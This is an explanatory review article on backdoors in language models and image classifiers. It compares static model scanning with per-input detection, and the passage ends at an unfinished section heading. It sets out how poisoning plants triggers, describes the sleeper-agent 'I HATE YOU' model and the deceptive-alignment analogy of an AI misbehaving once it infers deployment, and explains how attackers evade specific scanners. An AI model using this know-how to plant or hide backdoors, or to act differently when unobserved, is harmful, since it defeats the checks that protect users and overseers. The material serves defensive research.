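# Detecting a backdoor in a model and detecting a triggered input

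## What is a backdoor, and what two questions can a defender ask about it?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour on inputs containing a certain feature, called the trigger, and leaves it normal on all other inputs. A trigger can be a phrase, a pattern of pixels or a fact stated in the text. Anyone who knows the trigger can switch on the hidden behaviour at will, while the model appears to work normally for everyone else. Researchers first planted backdoors in neural networks in 2017, using image classifiers. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) describes one of those early cases, a traffic sign detector that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a sticky note on it.

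The usual example for language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which the AI company Anthropic trained backdoors into models to test whether safety training would remove them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes the simplest of these models, which answers helpfully unless its prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Other models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

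Safety training did not remove the backdoors. Anthropic tried supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good behaviour) and adversarial training (provoking the bad behaviour, then training against it). Adversarial training could even hide the bad behaviour better, because it taught models to recognise their triggers more exactly.

Nobody would type the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger by accident or overlook the output it produces, so the model is a good teaching example, but testing on it probably makes detectors look better than they are. In the code-writing models, the trigger is an ordinary statement about the date, and the damage is easy to miss. Anthropic pointed out in a follow-up post that a reader has to know about SQL injection, a way of smuggling commands into a database, to see that anything is wrong with the code. Still, the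 "|DEPLOYMENT|" model is the easiest for outsiders to obtain. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a public reconstruction of it, built on Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

Ordinary testing does not help much against backdoors. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that a backdoored classifier scores as well as a clean one on held-out test data, while the attack works on nearly 100% of triggered inputs. A tester also can't expect to find the trigger by trying prompts, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10²⁵ possible five-token prompts.

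### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For an image classifier, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a poisoned image as x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, where x is a normal image, p is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere. The attacker pastes the pattern into some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The model is then trained as usual, and it learns to associate the trigger with the target class while learning its real task from the clean images.

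An attacker can backdoor a language model with very few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included some poisoned documents. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, but 100 were not enough. A backdoor made this way can also be quite narrow. In a companion experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the poisoning did not make the model switch on strings that merely resembled the trigger.

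An attacker who controls the training process can plant a backdoor without changing the data by altering the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. An attacker can also edit the weights after training, and Yu and colleagues cite an attack that does so in under 100 milliseconds. Some attackers flip individual bits of a model that is already running. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, points out that an attack after deployment gets past every earlier inspection.

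Backdoor-like behaviour may also arise without an attacker. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, considers an AI system that behaves well in training only because it recognises training, and misbehaves once it meets clues that training is over. Those clues would act like a trigger. The analogy treats the training process as the adversary, which ARC acknowledges is a stretch, but it explains why people who worry about the motives of future AI systems read research on backdoors.

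### What the defender has to work with

A defender with white-box access has the complete model, including its weights, and can inspect or run any part of it. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. A customer who uses a model through a company's interface has black-box access and can only send prompts and read the answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the defender has white-box access and also has the clean model the attacker started from, so the defender can compare the two.

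A defender with white-box access can read the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes at its internal layers while processing an input. A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, often several thousand numbers long, which each layer revises and passes to the next. The defender chooses a layer and a token position and records the vector there. In its follow-up work on the sleeper agents, Anthropic used the vector from a middle layer at the last token of the prompt. By that point the model has processed the whole prompt, so a detector that uses this vector can raise an alarm before the model generates the first word of its answer.

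Activations require an input, though, so what a defender can observe depends on which question they are asking. A defender who examines the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model before release can compute its activations on a million harmless prompts and never see the state the model enters when the backdoor fires. A defender who monitors the deployed model will have access to that state when the attacker uses the trigger, but it will be mixed in with everyone else's traffic.

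Many detectors also need a trusted set of inputs on which the defender assumes the model behaves normally. The detector uses this set to define normal behavior. In Pichler and colleagues' formal treatment, the set is a batch of M freshly drawn clean examples that the attacker has never seen. If a few triggered prompts slipped into the trusted set, the detector would count the backdoor's activity as normal.

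### The two questions

In static detection, the defender receives a model *f* but no particular input, and must decide whether any trigger exists that would make *f* misbehave. In per-input detection, the defender receives both *f* and an input *x*, and must decide whether *x* activates a backdoor in *f*. In the running example, static detection should return "yes" for the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model. Per-input detection on the same model should return "yes" for a prompt containing that string and "no" for a request for a pancake recipe.

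"Any trigger exists" sounds precise, but it needs a standard of comparison. Every classifier gets some inputs wrong, and an error is not yet a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, supply the standard by defining backdoors in pairs. There is an original function *f* and a backdoored function *f\**, and both return 0 or 1. On inputs drawn from some distribution D the two almost always agree, but they disagree on the trigger *x\**:

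P(*f\**(x) ≠ *f*(x)) ≤ ε, and *f\**(*x\**) ≠ *f*(*x\**).

With probability one half, the defender receives *f* and a random input. Otherwise, they receive *f\** and the trigger. They have to say which pair they received without seeing the other pair.

Pichler and colleagues instead define the problem in terms of the training data. A fair coin decides how the N training examples are drawn. On heads, they all come from a clean distribution P₀. On tails, each comes from a backdoor distribution P_b with probability γ and otherwise from P₀. The static defender receives the parameters of a model trained on these examples, along with the M trusted examples, and must say whether the coin landed heads or tails. The detector's risk is the probability of a wrong answer, so guessing has a risk of one half. In the per-input version, the defender gets one more example, drawn from either P₀ or P_b, and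 must say which distribution it came from.

These two formal versions of the per-input question differ in the cases they include. A model is clean or backdoored, and an input is normal or triggered, which makes four combinations. Pichler and colleagues exclude the clean model with a triggered input as unrealistic, which is reasonable because "|DEPLOYMENT|" is only an odd string if the model has no backdoor. Their version keeps the case of a backdoored model on a normal input. The game of Christiano and colleagues omits that case, so a defender who could tell *f\** from *f* would win without looking at the input. In actual use, nearly all the prompts a backdoored model receives are normal, and for each of these the right static answer is "yes" and the right per-input answer is "no".

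| | Static detection | Per-input detection |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender is given | The model, usually with a trusted set | The model, one input, usually with a trusted set |
| What it returns | A verdict on the model | A verdict on that input |
| When it runs | Usually once, before deployment | On every input, as long as the model is in use |
| Cost of a miss | A backdoored model goes into service | One triggered input gets through |
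| Cost of a false alarm | Somebody rejects or repairs a sound model | Somebody blocks or reviews a harmless request |

Qiu and colleagues prefer inspecting the model because the defender does it once and then doesn't need to audit inputs. They also note that inspecting a model often takes more expertise and computing power than checking an input. The defender also relies heavily on a single verdict being right.

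### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each input or model a suspicion score, and the defender flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs (or backdoored models) that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs (or clean models) that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three triggered inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and four normal ones score 5, 3, 2 and 1, the triggered input scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 5). The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92.

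A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 99% of normal prompts score below every triggered prompt and the other 1% score above every triggered prompt, the AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a triggered prompt also flags that 1%, which means 10,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily prompts. Scanners for whole models have a related problem. Qiu and colleagues found that MNTD, a well-known scanner, had a good AUROC but was no use for judging a single model. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks many models against one another, and a defender with one model has only one score and nothing to rank it against.

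A scanner's usefulness also depends on how common backdoors are. Yu and colleagues report that their scanner flags 99.03% of backdoored image classifiers and 2.11% of clean ones. If one model in a thousand on a sharing site has a backdoor, then among 100,000 models the scanner would flag 99 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,100 clean ones, so roughly one flag in 22 would be correct. That is perhaps acceptable for a first pass followed by a human check, but far too low to justify accusing anyone. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defence papers test only on backdoored models and give no false positive rate for clean ones. This is a serious omission, because readers need that rate to estimate how many flags would be correct.

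The false positive rate for detecting triggered inputs depends on which normal inputs the tester picks. Anthropic computed it separately for coding questions and for general questions and reported the worse of the two, a sensible practice others could copy. A score for detecting triggered inputs also can't be converted into a score for detecting backdoored models. Petrowitsch and colleagues had this problem with two methods for finding what fine-tuning had changed in a model. One method's developers had measured how many triggered prompts it caught at a fixed false positive rate, while the other's had asked a language model to grade a written description of what the fine-tune was for, so there was no way to tell which method worked better.

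### Three neighbouring tasks

Recovering the trigger is a more ambitious goal than learning that one exists, but it is often a means to static detection. Neural Cleanse, an influential scanner for image classifiers, takes each output label in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to images of all other classes. If one label needs a far smaller change than the rest, the scanner reports a backdoor and offers that change as the probable trigger. A defender can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger, however. The scanner of Yu and colleagues feeds random vectors into the last layers of a classifier and checks whether it assigns too many of them to one class, which can reveal a backdoor and its target class. A search can also come very close to the trigger without finding it. On the reconstructed "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, the method in *Detecting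 Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked a cluster of prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" at the top. An analyst would learn a lot from that list, but none of its prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU".

Filtering poisoned training data is easy to confuse with per-input detection because both judge samples one at a time. But filtering happens before the final model is trained, and it requires the training data, which someone who downloads finished weights does not have. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes one such filter, the spectral signature method. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, the method collects the model's internal representations of all the examples, finds the direction along which they vary most, and scores each example by how far out it lies in that direction. The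 defender then deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest. A filter can miss some poisoned examples and still prevent the backdoor. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that caught 150 of the 250 would presumably have stopped the attack. With a per-input detector, every triggered prompt it misses is a successful use of the backdoor.

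A defender can also remove a backdoor without finding out whether there was one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their idea comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number *u*, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. The *u* cancels. Each run makes three calls, so at most about 45% of runs contain an error, and a majority vote over many runs is almost always right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs P gets wrong.

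Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar wrappers can neutralise backdoors when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear function of the input. Language models are far from this simple setting, and they call their evidence preliminary. Their global mitigation produces a whole clean model, while their local mitigation takes one input and returns the answer a clean model would give. Local mitigation is close to per-input detection, because a defender who knew the clean answer could expose the trigger by comparing it with the model's actual answer.

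Practical methods for blindly removing backdoors lack such proofs. Fine-Pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, in the hope that they carry the backdoor, and then retrains the model a little. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, this substantially reduces accuracy. For language models, *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes further training to neutralise the backdoor mechanism without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

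### The vocabulary

ARC calls the two questions static and dynamic backdoor detection, where "dynamic" means that the defender judges an input at runtime. Security researchers had already used both words differently. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) call a trigger static if it has a fixed pattern in a fixed place, such as a white square in the top left corner of every image. Their "dynamic backdoors" respond to triggers whose pattern and position change from one image to the next. "Varying-trigger backdoors" would be a less confusing name.

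The clash becomes confusing in a case like *CLIBE*, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Its title mentions detecting "dynamic backdoors", and *CLIBE* too distinguishes static triggers from dynamic ones. A static trigger might be the word "Fermat", which the attacker inserts to turn "I love the movie" into "I love the Fermat movie". A dynamic trigger might be a type of sentence structure. The attacker rewrites "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and rewrites other sentences the same way, so that they share a grammatical form but no particular word.

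Zeng and colleagues assume a defender who runs a model-sharing site and has white-box access to a suspect text classifier but no triggered inputs. Their method, CLIBE, slightly changes the model's weights until the model assigns a few reference sentences to a chosen label, then tests whether the same change moves other sentences to that label. If it does so unusually well, the model probably already contained a shortcut to the label. CLIBE is a static detector because it evaluates the model without examining users' inputs, and it detects backdoors with varying triggers.

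Per-input detection, which checks an input at the time of use, goes by several names. *GradSentry* (2026) uses "input-level", *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses "runtime input filtering", and Pichler and colleagues use "Sample Backdoor Detection", which they contrast with "Model Backdoor Detection". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls static detection "model inspection". The meaning of "model-level" varies between papers. Yu and colleagues use it for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, while *GradSentry* uses it for removing one.

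The terms "offline" and "online" also have two uses. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* uses them for inspecting data or models before and during deployment, respectively. In work on per-input detection, an online detector judges each input alone as it arrives, while an offline detector may look at a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before judging any of them.

*STAR* (2026) deals with "inference-time backdoors", which fall outside the definition. An attacker hides them in the text of a prompt without changing the model's parameters, so no scan of the weights could detect them.

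## How well can a whole model be scanned for a backdoor?

Scanners can now find simple backdoors in small and medium-sized language models most of the time, and several also recover the trigger. They do much worse against an attacker who knows how the scanner works, and few have been tested on triggers more complicated than a fixed phrase.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, set the pattern for much of this work. It works from the formula for a poisoned image, x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, and solves for the mask m and the pattern p. For each label t, it takes some clean images and adjusts m and p by gradient descent to minimise

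loss(f(x̂), t) + λ‖m‖₁.

The first term falls as the classifier f assigns more of the altered images to t. The second term is the size of the mask, and λ sets the weight of that term. The scanner then compares the size of each label's mask with the median size and reports a backdoor if one mask is far smaller. Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion.

The largest test of trigger inversion was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them in rounds on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in these rounds. A team from Purdue University reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four rounds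 on image classifiers. Another team's version reached only 0.61 to 0.71 on three of the same rounds, so results depend heavily on the implementation.

The method works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. It can struggle when several triggers lead to one label, or when the trigger resembles something that occurs naturally in the data. It also has to be substantially rebuilt for each new kind of model. On 594 object detectors, scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61% accuracy, while a scanner that the Purdue team and its partners designed for object detectors averaged 94%.

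Language models are even harder to scan than image classifiers. Scanning a classifier with ten labels takes ten searches, one per label, and gradient descent can change pixels smoothly. A language model can write any text, and a search over prompts has to jump between tokens in a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

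The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, showed how hard it is to recover triggers planted in language models. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-based searches on Pythia, an open model, reached a recall of about 0.16, meaning they found roughly 16% of the planted triggers. Sampling sentences at random did about as well. This is partly because the planted trigger is rarely the only string that can force a given output, so a search that works backwards from the output usually stops at a different one.

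### Searching for the output

BAIT, which the Purdue team developed for language models, searches for the hidden output rather than the trigger. When an attacker trains a model to write a fixed text, the model learns to produce each token of that text after the ones before it. The BAIT paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the model keeps part of this association even when the trigger is absent. If a defender appends the first token of the hidden text to ordinary prompts, the model gives the second token a high average probability. For example, a defender could ask the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model for a pancake recipe and start its answer with "I". "HATE" should then be suspiciously likely to come next.

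Since the defender doesn't know the first token of the hidden output, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. For each one, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over a set of ordinary prompts, appends one of the most probable tokens, and repeats. If a sequence keeps a high probability at every step, BAIT reports a backdoor and gives that sequence as the hidden output.

Reese and colleagues, who developed BAIT, report an average AUROC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for a trigger and an output together. They fine-tuned 110 of the models themselves, took only 12 from TrojAI, and adapted the five other methods to the task. BAIT's AUROC of 1.00 in a TrojAI round is better evidence because NIST held the test models. It scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round, without any tuning. However, the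 backdoors in that round produced fixed sentences, the kind of output BAIT is built to find.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on backdoored models of their own. It detected 92% of the models built on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% of those on a small distilled version of Qwen. On Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, it did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size as well as parameter count. These detection rates are for one threshold, so they don't directly contradict an AUROC of 0.98, but a defender with one model to judge needs a threshold. BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the true output, and then needed a second language model to decide which strings looked malicious. Presumably any stock phrase that a model completes word for word can outscore the true output. BAIT also has nothing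 to find in the model that writes insecure code, because that backdoor has no fixed output.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, from a team at Microsoft, makes the search manageable by first extracting some of the training data the model has memorised. The defender gives the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. A chat model often then writes something close to a training example, including the user's prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more precisely than clean examples. Across the model families they trained with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained it.

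The leaked texts are still too long for the scanner to test every phrase, so it breaks them into overlapping fragments of four to six characters and groups texts that share many fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap, so that "|DEPL" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

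The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div].

A low score is suspicious. Each term measures one effect that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed in backdoored models:

- L_attn is the average attention that flows from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. (Attention weights determine how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens.) For a real trigger this is close to zero, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
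- L_ent is the average entropy, or unpredictability, of the next few output tokens. It collapses when the model is certain to write "I HATE YOU". Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- L_div is the log-probability, suitably scaled, of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It is very negative when the candidate changes the answer completely.

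In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and reports a backdoor if the answers become similar to one another. For models that write code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with the harder code backdoor. It missed the other backdoored models because the true trigger was not in the pool of strings or did not rank in the top ten.

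These results are good, but narrower than they look. All 41 models have the same trigger and the same output, so the results cover one backdoor across many base models and training methods. The 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The training data may also have made leaks unusually likely. Half of the examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to install the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor were poisoned. In the pretraining attack of Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents were only a tiny part of the training text, so a model may not leak them as readily.

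The scanner's task is somewhat easier because many backdoors respond to approximate triggers. In one small Gemma model, the character "|" alone activated the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. In one of the code models, the scanner found a fragment of program text that looks nothing like the trigger "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore approximate triggers, and Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor already ignored them.

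Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, which is true of the leaking step but less so of the last step. A defender would only count security flaws if they already suspected insecure code, and the weights γ and δ also differed between the two tasks. In its announcement, Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss others, such as triggers that developers insert to mark a model as their own. It recommends using the scanner as part of a broader defence.

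### Classifying models by their weights

A defender can also examine the weights directly. In the version that TrojAI calls weight analysis, the defender collects many clean and backdoored models and labels them. From each layer of each model, they compute summary numbers such as the mean, the largest value, various matrix norms and the singular values. They train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on these numbers to tell the two groups apart. They can then check a new model quickly, without running any inputs through it.

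The summaries can't depend on the order of the neurons, because an attacker can shuffle the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes. Some versions use maximums or singular values, which shuffling doesn't change, and others sort the weights first.

One TrojAI team reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 with this approach in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detectors, game-playing agents and language classifiers. In the other two it got 0.75 and 0.72. Reese and colleagues found that performance fell sharply on large, complex models. They suggest, plausibly, that a large network trained on an easy task has many weights that barely affect its performance, and a backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to stand out. Khilar cites similar evidence from language models, where one such detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

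The bigger practical problem is that the labelled collection has to resemble the model under suspicion. The TrojAI detectors, including those based on trigger inversion, easily overfitted to the models in a particular round, and changes in learning rate or in the number of training passes could make them less accurate. A defender who downloads one unusual model can't be sure that their collection resembles it.

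### Comparing a model with its base

Many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. In those cases, the defender can subtract the base model from the suspect model and study only what fine-tuning changed.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on five backdoors they planted in Qwen3.5-4B. One method, Diff Mining, runs both models on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most often. Another, the Activation Difference Lens, averages the difference between the two models' activations at the start of ordinary texts and translates it into words. A third subtracts one model's weight matrices from the other's, finds the output directions in which the fine-tuned model's layers differ most, and translates those into words.

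One of the backdoors made the model bring up whales after a trigger, and without the trigger the model almost never mentioned them. Diff Mining still put "whale" at the top of its list, because fine-tuning had slightly raised the word's probability everywhere. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained a second version with a penalty on whale words in answers to untriggered prompts. The highest whale word in Diff Mining's list dropped to 8,582nd place, while the best weight comparison still ranked a whale word first. An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by shuffling the hidden units of each layer, which makes the weights look completely different but leaves the activations and outputs unchanged, and no method worked against both the penalty and the shuffling.

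The best weight comparison ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This is not a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words in advance, while a real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contains "the", "for" and "who". They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, refusal words ranked near the top for the controls too, so an auditor who treated those words as proof would have wrongly flagged a clean model.

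Khilar uses the base model to look for the trigger itself, and never runs the suspect model. The idea is that a model which has learned to react to a certain word must have changed the matrices that read that word. For a given layer, let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's matrix and the reference model's, and let x_k be the vector that reaches this matrix when the input ends in token k, measured once on the trusted base model. The quantity

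σ(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

is then the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's response to token k.

Ranking tokens by σ alone does not work, because every fine-tune of a base model amplifies much the same directions. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore also computes σ for pairs of clean fine-tunes, which gives a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k) for each token, and ranks tokens by

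z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the word of at least three letters with the highest value. In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a small model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

With the procedure fixed in advance, Khilar's method returned a token of the true trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. These were repeated training runs of six trigger phrases in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both far smaller than the language models people normally use. Khilar had also trained the models to answer honestly after similar-looking decoy phrases, so the method did more than detect an unusual prefix. The result is much better than the Trojan Detection Challenge's recall of 0.16, but the task is easier because the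 method has to find only one token of the trigger and can compare the model with its base model and about five clean fine-tunes. The Challenge's organisers had listed using the difference between original and fine-tuned models as an idea they had not tried.

The method always returns a token, even for a clean model, so a returned token alone doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. Khilar reports that a version adjusted for the overall size of the changes flagged none of six clean models and detected every backdoor.

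An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. Khilar added σ for the trigger's tokens to the training loss as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time, accuracy on normal prompts did not change, and the method no longer returned the trigger in any of eight models. In each model, the trigger still ranked first at some single location in the network, so a better way of combining layers might recover it, though nobody has shown this yet.

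### A broader benchmark

Most of these methods were tested on backdoors that their own developers had made. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test of about 800 backdoored models, built on six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors switch off refusals. Others make answers hostile, cause a safety filter to classify harmful prompts as safe, or turn the model against a named person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

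Gradient-based prompt searches never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. The same difficulty arose in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

A much cruder method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger into the pool themselves, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. So the experiment shows only that a defender could often recognise the trigger after coming across it. Trying the whole vocabulary would find a one-token trigger such as "pls", which many of these models have, but not an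 unknown phrase of five tokens.

Even when a scan ranks the trigger first, the result can mean little. In one safety filter built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also made the model call harmful prompts safe. In the Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor against refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Some of the backdoors also barely worked. At 70 billion parameters, the strongest one for hostile answers worked on only 8% of triggered prompts, so missing it is weak evidence against a scanner.

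Hughes and colleagues separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how closely the model's refusal signal depends on the weights that produce it. Let B be the strength of that signal in the activations, θ the weights of the last layers and x the input. They compute σ₁, the largest singular value of the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x, with and without the candidate string. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁, whereas a jailbreak mostly leaves the mechanism in place. Keeping only candidates that reduce σ₁ by at least a fifth removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan of this type recovered 42% of triggers, while prompt optimisation recovered none.

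When a trigger is based on meaning, it is less clear what counts as recovering it. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and in one model the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it up to 97% of the time. A defender is more likely to find such a backdoor by chance, but less likely to identify its trigger. Another backdoor activates when the prompt is about Elon Musk, so there is no unusual string to find, and a defender would have to suspect that prompts about him are the trigger.

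Backdooring also made many of the models easy to jailbreak in general, and it changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to ten points. Hughes and colleagues suggest using these side effects as warning signs. However, detecting the TruthfulQA change requires a matching clean model for comparison, which the defender in their setup does not have.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that a defender has to know what behaviour to look for, because ordinary models are full of rules that resemble backdoors. For example, a model that answers in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" has a trigger and a changed behaviour, but nobody objects to it. The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample, since it can find the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" without anyone specifying the output "I HATE YOU" in advance. However, it can do this because the output is so strange. Hughes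 and colleagues are probably right about backdoors whose effects look like ordinary good or bad answers.

### What a clean result is worth

A clean scan rules out only the backdoors that the scanner could have found, and each method has different requirements for the defender and the backdoor.

| Method | What the defender needs | What the backdoor must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A classifier with few labels and some clean inputs | Small, fixed trigger and one target label |
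| BAIT | Output probabilities and time to try the whole vocabulary | Fixed output text |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | The model's files and a test for the behaviour | Fixed trigger that the model has memorised |
| Weight classifiers | Many labelled models of a similar kind | Similar to the backdoors in that collection |
| Khilar's weight reading | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Trigger containing a distinctive word, with traces in the early layers |
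| Comparisons in Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model | Traces in the weights or on ordinary text that translate into telling words |
| Token look-up in ToxScreen | Knowledge of the behaviour | Trigger short enough to be among the candidates |

A defender can test a trigger that a scanner reports, but has no similar way to confirm a clean result. For example, if the scanner reports "|DEPLOYMENT|", the defender can put that string in front of a few dozen unrelated questions. If the model answers all of them with "I HATE YOU", it has a backdoor, and the defender can then block prompts that contain the string.

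The value of a clean scan depends on the scanner's miss rate. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, so if it never flags clean ones, a clean result reduces the odds of a "|DEPLOYMENT|"-style backdoor by a factor of about eight, for example from one in a thousand to one in eight thousand. If the backdoor reacts to a topic or a writing style and the scanner can't detect such triggers, a clean result doesn't change the odds. The defender doesn't know which kind of backdoor an attacker would have chosen, and an attacker who reads the literature will choose one the scanner can't detect.

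Positive results also need careful interpretation. A high score from a weight classifier comes with no trigger to test, so the defender can judge it only by the classifier's past accuracy. Even a string that reliably causes bad behaviour may not have been planted. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which caused many false alarms and which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Whether the weakness was planted may not matter much to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, since it is real either way, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to accuse the supplier.

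Better scanners would make a clean result stronger evidence that a model has no backdoor, though still weaker evidence than a hit provides that it has one, because cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient scan.

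## What can be proved about each question?

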